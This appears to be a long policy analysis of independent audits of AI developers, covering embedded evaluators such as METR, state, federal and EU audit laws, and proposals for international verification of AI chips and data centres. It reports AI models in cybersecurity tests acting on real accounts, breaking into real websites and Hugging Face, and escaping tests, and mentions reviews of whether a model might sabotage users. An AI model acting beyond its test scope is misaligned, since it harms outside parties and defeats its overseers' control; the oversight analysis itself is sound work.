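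Auditors have faced this problem before. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. After Enron collapsed in a fraud, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Accenture began as Andersen's consulting arm but separated from it before the collapse. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that some critics of Anthropic's arrangements make the same comparison and conclude that only state regulation would be enough.

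Accenture's advantages are that it can hire far more people than a nonprofit and that it knows how large companies use AI. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive and that the details were still being worked out. Anthropic said it would pay directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". Anthropic would then no longer pay Accenture directly for the evaluations, but the two companies would still have their joint business.

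METR avoids both problems because it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties are common in a small field where many people have worked or studied together, but readers cannot easily judge how much they affect a report.

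METR also depends on the companies in a way that does not appear in its financial accounts. METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. If a company stopped cooperating, METR would lose no donations, at least at first, but the research that donors pay for would suffer. This puts pressure on METR to soften its reports, as happens to UN missions that need a government's consent to operate. So far, the companies also choose their own evaluators.

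Goodfire may be closer to a contractor than an inspector, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in favour of its independence. But an evaluator has a conflict of interest if its owners might one day get rich by selling it to the company it evaluates, even if nobody mentions an offer during the work.

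### Critical reviews that METR published

So far there is little evidence that METR has softened its reports on Anthropic. In March 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the people using it. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy and sent a revised version during the review. METR disclosed that the public version contained five redactions, and it accepted that four of them protected intellectual property or commercially sensitive information. In its full review, METR (2026) said the label on the fifth, "public safety", should also have mentioned operational security. It judged that revealing any of the five passages would do Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk.

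A second review, in May, was harsher. It concerned the danger that AI might speed up AI research faster than anyone could control. METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR employee-like access, and METR has since published reviews of two sections of the next risk report.

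A company that punished criticism would not have behaved this way. But METR had criticized Anthropic's reasoning, not revealed misconduct, and readers could find many of the weak points in Anthropic's own published report. A finding that forced Anthropic to delay a valuable product would test its tolerance much more.

Voluntary exercises have another weakness, which published reviews cannot show: a company may be able to leave without anyone announcing it. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents they were using internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. But if a company can leave such an exercise unannounced, the published report will cover only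 the companies that were content to stay.

The September pledges make a silent departure harder, because journalists know that METR's six people are at Anthropic and would notice if they left. A gradual loss of access would be harder to spot, so it matters that METR is allowed to describe the limits on its access in public. METR has said that its report on Anthropic will do so.

### Thefts from evaluators and accidents in testing

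An evaluator that holds secrets from several rival AI companies is an attractive target for spies and thieves. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a digital key that gave access to public AI models, and later searched systematically for weaknesses in METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case. It did not link the attacks to a state or a rival company, and an ordinary criminal could have stolen the key to use the models for free.

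No publicly documented case has turned up of someone stealing a company's secrets from an evaluator. That is only moderately reassuring, because victims may not notice a theft or may keep it quiet. METR (2026) reports that it sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and that only selected staff can see the strictest level. Having evaluators work on company premises with company computers also reduces the risk of theft, but the company can then see which files they open and may work out what they suspect before they are ready to raise it.

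Evaluators can also cause harm themselves. An AI model in a hacking test can do damage if the test is not sealed off from the outside world. UN inspectors in Iraq could embarrass their hosts, but the samples they took did not harm anyone.

In at least two outside evaluations in the summer of 2026, AI models acted on real systems that were not part of the test. In one, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, models from OpenAI and another company used real accounts and services. The institute counted 19 such events, two involving OpenAI's model. It had deliberately given the models internet access but had not told them clearly how they could use it. In the other, the security firm Irregular meant to keep the models offline but misconfigured the test, and an OpenAI model broke into a real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. OpenAI (2026) described both incidents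 in August.

Irregular paused its evaluations. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, how testers isolate them and when they must stop. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. It has since allowed them again under new requirements for testers, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

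These precautions were justified, but they also give companies a respectable reason to restrict evaluators. Some restrictions hinder evaluators only a little. A sealed test, for example, can still show whether a model can break into a simulated network. A ban on lowering a model's safeguards would hinder them much more, because evaluators lower safeguards to find out what the model could do if someone got around them. OpenAI's review covers requests to lower safeguards. Moving every test in-house would not solve the problem, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from one of OpenAI's own tests.

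### Bank examiners and levels of assurance

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place staff there to spot dangers before they reach the public. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

Bank examiners differ from METR mainly in having more power. They have a legal right to see a bank's books, and the bank can neither choose nor dismiss them. Supervisors can also fine a bank or order it to stop a risky practice. METR is at Anthropic under a contract, and if it finds something alarming, it can only tell Anthropic and then the public.

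METR can publish its findings, which gives it an advantage over American bank examiners, whose findings are mostly confidential, partly because bad news could start a bank run. This partly makes up for METR's lack of formal power, because customers, investors and lawmakers can react to what it publishes. Publication also gives an AI company more reason to worry about what evaluators see, and so to negotiate over redactions.

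Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison makes Anthropic look worse. He told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". His industry sells security testing, so he has some interest in larger audits, but his point about numbers is fair. Six people with an employee's access also receive an employee's volume of documents, and the Hugging Face investigators had already needed AI agents to read theirs. Larger numbers and legal powers are not enough either, since resident examiners were working in the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis and did not prevent it.

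"Frontier AI Auditing", a framework published in January 2026, offers a more precise way to compare these arrangements. It had 47 co-authors and came from AVERI, an institute led by Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the framework defines four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors.

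On that scale, OpenAI's pilots look closest to the lowest level, since they last weeks or months and cover agreed models and questions. METR's position at Anthropic is probably higher, because its team has a wider remit and can follow the company's work as it happens. Neither comes near the highest level, because both companies supply the records and computers their evaluators rely on, and the evaluators have no obvious way to detect a training run a company leaves out. Random visits to declared laboratories would have had the same weakness in the search for germ weapons, since they would not have covered undeclared sites.

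Anthropic's three tiers describe what an evaluator may see and publish, while assurance levels describe how confident the public can be in the result. A company could give a single evaluator the highest tier of access and still provide little assurance, because one person could read only a small part of the records. If evaluators stated each audit's assurance level, readers could tell a six-week study of test quality from a long investigation of a whole company, even when both are called "embedded".

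## Laws that would let auditors into AI companies

METR's six evaluators work at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have them. In early December 2026, no American law in force could make an AI company admit an outside auditor. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and a bill in Congress would let the federal government order an assessment at any time. The European Commission can already demand access to AI models sold in Europe.

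### Audit clauses that disappeared

California's legislature passed the first serious attempt at such a law, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for anything risky, and could give the public a false sense of security. Google, Meta and OpenAI had criticised the bill, while Anthropic had said that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs.

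An earlier version of the following year's bill, SB 53, would have required annual audits from 2030. Legislators removed that clause shortly before passing the bill in September 2025, and Newsom signed it. New York's RAISE Act also lost an audit clause before it passed in June 2025. Both laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

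The deletions alone do not show who asked for the audits to be removed. Companies may well have done so, since trade groups had campaigned against both bills, but sponsors also drop clauses to win over a governor who might otherwise veto the whole bill.

In September 2026, Newsom signed California's SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 began as a voluntary scheme in which state-approved private bodies would certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 began as a proposed public register of AI auditors. The policy writer Anton Leicht counts California among a few states that have adopted "independent verification organisations", private bodies that check AI companies under public rules.

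### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rules to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train. Each must hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. The company may pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The law does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would disqualify it from auditing Anthropic.

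The auditor checks whether the company has published the required documents and followed its own safety plan. A company with a weak plan could therefore pass by following it.

The auditor is entitled to see all "materials reasonably necessary" for the job, but the law does not mention interviews with staff. It forbids companies to punish safety staff for reporting dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it does not cover reports to auditors. After the dismissals at OpenAI, an engineer might reasonably decide not to talk to an auditor.

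The company must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions to protect things like trade secrets and security. State officials who ask for the report also get a redacted copy, so perhaps only the auditor will know if a company redacts too much.

The House passed the bill unanimously and only five senators voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, which shows that AI companies do not oppose every audit law, but this one requires fairly little of them.

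### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill is much stronger. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in July 2026. It would require annual audits of developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million. Those that had spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also need a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

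| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act annual audit | FRONTIER Act licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the company obey the law and follow its own safety plan? | Did it follow its own safety plan? | Are its plan and safeguards good enough? |
| Access | Materials | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months, and whenever the government orders it |
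| Who picks the auditor | The company | The company | The company, from licensed organisations |
| What the government sees | Redacted report | Unclear, because clauses conflict | Full report |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million a day | $1 million a day |

The verifier would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of causing a catastrophe, including when only the company's own staff use the model. It would send its report to the government and the company at the same time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend work on the model.

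A verifier chosen and paid by the company has a reason to be lenient. To offset this, the bill would revoke the verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless it had reported the problem and the company failed to fix it. The threat may work for a large auditing firm with many clients, but is probably weaker for a small one that depends on a single AI company.

The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write the licensing rules but sets no deadline for granting a licence. Companies would not need a verifier until a year after the department had licensed one with capacity for a new client. An administration that disliked inspections could therefore postpone them indefinitely by not licensing any verifiers.

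Even a willing administration would have few organisations to choose from. Leicht describes METR as the closest thing to an evaluator that can both work inside a company and investigate incidents, but thinks the government should not rely on one organisation.

The bill is still in committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which should help her, but she will have to reintroduce the bill because unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January.

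### The price of refusing

The European Union's AI Act has let the European Commission inspect AI more directly since August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to investigate serious risks, or when a company's documents don't show whether the company is complying. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Because the Commission chooses the experts, the Act avoids the conflict of interest in the American laws. But the experts would evaluate only the model, so they would not sit among the company's staff and watch decisions being made, as METR does at Anthropic.

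A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table shows the maximum fine a hypothetical company with $10 billion in annual revenue would pay for refusing to cooperate for a year.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, first violation | $1 million | 0.01% |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | $365 million | 3.65% |
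| EU AI Act | $300 million | 3% |

If the company expected a damaging report to delay a product and cost it $500 million in sales, refusing would be cheaper than admitting the auditor under all three laws. Fines alone might not secure access. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General could also ask a court to order the company to comply, and the Commission can restrict a model or remove it from the European market. The Illinois audit rules carry only the fine. But a company that refused openly would also alarm its customers and investors, which may matter more to it than a $1 million fine.

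### Promises to the White House

The Trump administration has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government access to advanced models for 30 days before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. A consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* says Trump delayed signing the stricter draft after objections from industry figures, including David Sacks. This is one person's account, and companies can have good reasons to dislike a 90-day wait.

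The rules for these reviews were still confidential in September, when advocates asked the president to publish them (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Unless the rules are public, outsiders cannot check whether a company has done what it agreed to do.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, so a company that disagreed with its auditor could end the audit without breaking a legal obligation.

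### Standards, secrets and cost

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, says legislators must first define what an AI audit would measure and against what standard. He suggested borrowing standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His concern is reasonable because financial auditors compare accounts with detailed rules, and nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether a model might deceive its developers.

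Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees an advantage in leaving technical standards out of the law. Under the FRONTIER Act, each verifier would propose its own methods for the government to approve, so the methods could change as models do. But two verifiers could then reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a company could hire the more lenient one.

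Companies also fear that auditors will leak their secrets, as drug companies did when governments negotiated inspections for biological weapons. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both allow a form of managed access, in which annual auditors may have to read documents on the company's premises without copying them. These restrictions cannot stop an auditor from remembering one company's methods when visiting a rival.

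The industry's main cost figure comes from CCIA's chief economist, who estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is almost no help in working out what audits would cost. A developer that needed a licensed verifier would be spending at least $3.3 billion a year on AI. If verification cost $50 million a year, an invented but generous figure, it would add at most about 1.5% to that spending.

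Another objection is that audits would slow American companies while their Chinese rivals carried on. That would be a strong argument against requiring companies to get an auditor's approval before releasing a model, but neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act requires this. The federal government could stop a model only if it found that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue for mandatory checks in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, citing break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic's models had got into three outside organisations during testing months earlier, and nobody had noticed at the time. Freedman and Hadfield say no independent institution would have found out if Anthropic had kept quiet. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that backs the FRONTIER Act.

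This example supports a duty to report incidents more clearly than audits. Anthropic found the break-ins by reviewing its records after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor with access to the same records might have found the break-ins earlier, but only if they had checked the relevant ones.

Leicht makes a better argument for a mandate. He expects evaluators to become more critical once the government requires a company to admit them. The requirement would help only partly if the company could still replace them with friendlier ones. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the panel on which Schruers spoke that his state was considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors. A government could assign the auditors itself and pay them from a fee on the whole industry.

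### The fight over state laws

Technology companies and the Trump administration have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, Republican leaders considered adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). That failed too, and in March 2026 PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reported that they planned to attach a ban to a package of child safety bills.

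In December 2025 Trump also signed an order that set up a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. The department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before any court ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Colorado's governor had been wary of the original law since he signed it in 2024.

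In July 2026, Illinois was the only state that required audits of the largest AI developers, and it let them comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, if one ever exists. The patchwork of state rules that companies complain about therefore hardly extended to audits. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills on all subjects in 2025, of which 131 became law.

The FRONTIER Act would have removed even the Illinois audits. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes an early draft of the wider package it came from, which would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July indefinitely barred states from imposing new audit duties on developers. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the federal government would take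 over the safety rules of California, New York and Illinois. If the Commerce Department then licensed no verifiers, only the bill's annual audits would remain.

Trahan reversed this in an outline she released on 19 November. It would let states keep any law that protects the public better than the federal one. That would keep the Illinois audits in place if they proved stricter in some respect, but it would not give companies the single set of rules they want. Some conservatives also dislike overriding state laws. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

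Both sides have spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes separate state AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

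The effect of this money is uncertain. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argues there is only weak evidence that a similar fund for the cryptocurrency industry swung elections. But a fund can influence legislators without defeating anyone, because a legislator who sees a colleague attacked over an audit bill may quietly weaken their own.

### Telling rejection from obstruction

Rejecting an audit law because it is badly written is not obstruction, even if the rejection pleases the companies. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 fits this description fairly well. He gave his reasons in public, signed a narrower safety law a year later, and signed two bills on outside checking in 2026. The deletion of the audit clauses from SB 53 and the RAISE Act is harder to judge. Letters and meeting records from the weeks before the deletions could show whether companies asked for the changes and what reasons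 they gave.

Another way to test an objection is to meet it and see whether opponents still refuse. Russia did so over Syria when it vetoed Japan's 30-day extension of the investigation. Trade groups say they object to conflicting state rules, so Congress could offer them strict national audit rules that replace every state's. A group that still refused would probably be objecting to the audits themselves.

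The FRONTIER Act as introduced came close to that offer. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising it, but this is weak evidence because a group can stay silent for many reasons. Trahan's new version would be a worse test, since a company could honestly oppose it for leaving state rules in place.

Companies' public positions may also differ from what they fund. OpenAI supported the Illinois audits while its president, Greg Brockman, was funding Leading the Future. He gave the money personally, so the donations do not show that the company was working against audits it claimed to support. Records of what OpenAI's own lobbyists asked for in Illinois and Washington would be better evidence.

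The Illinois audits should show more from 2028, when companies will have to explain their redactions in general terms and each report must list the auditor's conflicts of interest and the information it reviewed. A company could still argue against stricter laws in good faith if it hired an auditor with no other business ties to it and let its staff talk freely. The same argument would be less credible from a company that hired a business partner as its auditor and blacked out most of the findings.

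## Proposals for inspecting AI development between states

The Illinois audits will cover companies that an American state can fine. As of early December 2026, no country had agreed to let another country or an international body inspect its AI development.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", with a meeting due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to prevent misunderstandings, exchange good practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. These aims do not require either country to admit outside inspectors.

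After Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Inspectors would struggle to check that promise, because they would need to see how each country's armed forces make decisions. Trump also told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not defined them, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. At the summit of Pacific leaders in the same city, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

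Researchers have worked out in much more detail than governments what inspectors might do.

### What inspectors would check

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, so most proposals start with the chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, assume that each country declares its large data centres and what it uses them for. Inspectors would then need to establish four things:

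1. The chips really did the work that the country declared.
2. That work obeyed the agreed rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large jobs.
4. The country has no large data centres that it left out.

A country that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a violation under each of the first three checks but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the country would build one.

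Baker and colleagues describe six methods: security features inside the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They say each could in principle cover all four checks, so a violator would have to defeat all six. But the methods are less independent politically than technically, because all except national intelligence depend heavily on the host's cooperation, which the host could withdraw from all five on the same day.

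The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects AI much smarter than humans to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban any training that takes more than $10^{24}$ calculations. That limit is a hundredth of the threshold for the Illinois audits, and some models already released took more calculations to train. Training between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ calculations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

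The limit of 16 chips would make hidden training slow. An Nvidia H100, the chip the treaty uses as its measure, can do about $2\times10^{15}$ simple calculations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the banned level. A violator could go faster by linking many small groups of chips, so inspectors would have to search for equipment that fits in a cupboard. Baker and colleagues try to find only data centres with thousands of chips, partly because searching for smaller ones would intrude on ordinary computing. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, MIRI's lower threshold requires more transparency and so exposes more of the host's other secrets.

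Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips and could use challenge inspections to look for undeclared ones. The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council. If the council needed votes from both, either could block a finding against itself, as each pair of countries could in Korea. The draft partly avoids this problem by supporting each country's own efforts to verify the other's compliance. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

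### What is ready to use

Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged in the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most of the methods they studied needed years of research, and they gave rough estimates for several of them.

| Method | Readiness in November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Visiting data centres to count chips and install cameras | Usable immediately, if the host allows access |
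| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Likely to be effective, with strong precedents |
| Limiting how fast data can leave a group of chips, so that it cannot join a larger training run | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| Attaching a secure device that compares a chip's memory with the declared work | One version could take less than two years to design and test |
| Repeating samples of the declared work | Needs a computing centre that both sides trust |
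| Having chips report their own location | Probably needs better protection against tampering |

The methods that are ready rely on people, whom the host can easily keep out. The technical methods would need fewer visits but have received little funding. Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific problems they listed were receiving little or no work in early 2025. The main funding they identified was $4.1 million in grants for secure devices in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced the following year.

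### Visits to data centres

The host could refuse visas, delay a team at the gate, build a hidden room or leave a site off its list. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors guard against hidden rooms by checking a data centre's design and visiting during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Cameras could then show whether anyone had moved the chips.

Undeclared sites are a harder problem. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings. Few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could track a random sample of chips from the factory until the owners destroy them. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the nuclear-related goods under international export controls. But companies have already sold millions of chips, so inspectors could not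 be sure they had seen them all, as with Iran's centrifuges.

Belfield also proposes a reward for letting inspectors in. Only countries whose AI rules an international agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. This might persuade countries that depend on imports, but it offers little to the United States. China would gain only if the United States lifted its own restrictions, but Bessent said in November that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

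### The cost of a free refusal

Suppose a country declares 200 data centres, four of which break the agreement, and inspectors visit 20 at random a year. The formula used earlier for nuclear tests gives them about a 35% chance each year of choosing at least one of the four.

Suppose the host may refuse four visits a year without penalty, perhaps to protect military secrets. It can then refuse every visit to the four sites in violation, so inspectors will never see a violation. The table shows what happens with fewer refusals. The results hold if inspectors don't replace refused visits, the same four sites stay in violation, and inspectors recognise any violation they see.

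| Free refusals each year | Chance of finding a violation in one year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 88% |
| 1 | 5% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 2% |
| 3 | Less than 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Even one free refusal in 20 visits would cut the yearly chance of finding a violation by about six sevenths, though negotiators might regard it as a small concession. To find a violation, inspectors would have to choose two of the four sites in the same year.

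If refusal itself counts as a breach, each year the host has a 35% chance of having to either let inspectors see a violation at one of the four sites or commit a breach by turning them away. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal as a breach of procedure, and note that governments can also presume that a refusal hides a real violation.

The presumption is risky, as Iraq showed. Suppose an honest country has ten secret military data centres among its 200. Inspectors would choose one of the ten each year on average, so the country would regularly have to expose a secret site or commit a breach. Managed access would help if inspectors could check the chips without learning what the armed forces use them for.

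Baker and colleagues would let inspectors respond to unclear evidence in steps. They could ask for an explanation, investigate the suspicious site more closely or demand more intrusive checks. In an extreme case, they could ask the host to switch off some or all of its declared data centres during the investigation. A similar rule might work for refusals, with a host that refuses an inspection having to leave the site idle. An honest host could then keep its secret, while a violator would have to interrupt the banned work or move it. Idle data centres are expensive, so honest hosts would still have a reason to agree on managed access.

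These proposals work only if the host state fears the consequences of a breach. Iran kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear plants even after its referral to the Security Council.

### Measuring what the chips do

Inspectors can count chips without learning what the chips compute. Several proposals therefore require the host to declare every large job, including how many chips it used and for how long. Inspectors then repeat random pieces of the declared work to see whether they get roughly the same results, and use sensors to estimate how much work the chips did in total. If the declared jobs account for nearly all of that total, little capacity is left for secret jobs.

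This kind of bookkeeping could enforce a high limit on computation much sooner than a low one. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the sensors had a 5% margin of error (an invented figure), the host could hide 360,000 chip-hours. At half speed, that is enough for about $1.3\times10^{24}$ calculations, which would break MIRI's proposed ban but is only slightly over 1% of the Illinois threshold.

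The host might tamper with its chips or feed the sensors false data. The chips' designers and manufacturers might also have left a secret weakness in them, which matters if the inspectors come from a rival country. Security features inside chips would reveal the most about what the chips are doing, but researchers with small budgets have broken similar features in other products. Replacing four million chips with more secure ones would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

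Baker and colleagues consider separate devices easier to secure, although inspectors might need millions of them. The inspecting country could build spying equipment into the devices, as American technicians reportedly did with the UN's camera relays in Iraq. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple designs, publish them and take apart random samples. The host could also keep the devices off the internet, so that they could not easily send data to the inspecting country or receive a command to disable the chips.

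Repeating the host's work raises a similar problem, because inspectors would need access to its models and data. One proposed solution is a computing centre that each side guards against the other. The inspectors would supply and run the computers, while the host would let only a small amount of information leave, such as whether a test was passed. Software could do most of the checking, whereas UNMOVIC's inspectors in Iraq had to see sensitive information for themselves.

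### Interviews and whistleblowers

Large AI projects involve many people who might reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would report it. If the host told only 20 people about the violation, the chance would fall to 18%, and it may be even lower because the host would choose people loyal to it.

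The host could also coach staff before interviews or send impostors in their place. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check employees' identities against published work and test whether they know what someone in their job should know. Inspectors would ask only questions from an agreed list, to avoid using interviews to collect trade secrets.

Whistleblowing depends on employees being willing to talk, and the host may be watching them. Under one proposal, the host would regularly send all its relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same length of time, so the host could not tell from the timing who had reported something. Employees could privately read their employer's declarations about their own work and point out anything false. This arrangement would protect them much more than OpenAI's staff are protected when they talk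 to Apollo's evaluators.

The meetings might still not protect a whistleblower if only a few people could have made the report. A government could charge that person with treason, as Russian-backed authorities charged two local OSCE employees in Ukraine. Baker and colleagues mention asylum and money as possible incentives. The American securities regulator paid whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, but money is less persuasive to someone whose family cannot leave the country. Paying only for allegations that inspectors can confirm would discourage false ones.

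These methods may also weaken as AI systems take over more of the research, because fewer people will know what a company is doing. Hosts would still need workers to build and maintain data centres, and some of those workers could notice an undeclared site.

### National intelligence

States can use spies and satellites to monitor AI development without the host's permission, but the host can respond by hiding its data centres, encrypting its communications and telling fewer people about the work. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not what its chips are computing, much as they could not show what was inside a missile canister at Votkinsk.

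The country that collects the intelligence may also exaggerate it, or withhold the evidence to protect a source. Baker and colleagues suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States to look for Chinese violations and on China to look for American ones, since each would want to catch the other. This would not help if both broke the agreement and preferred to keep quiet. A smaller country would also have to decide whom to believe when one made an accusation that the other denied.

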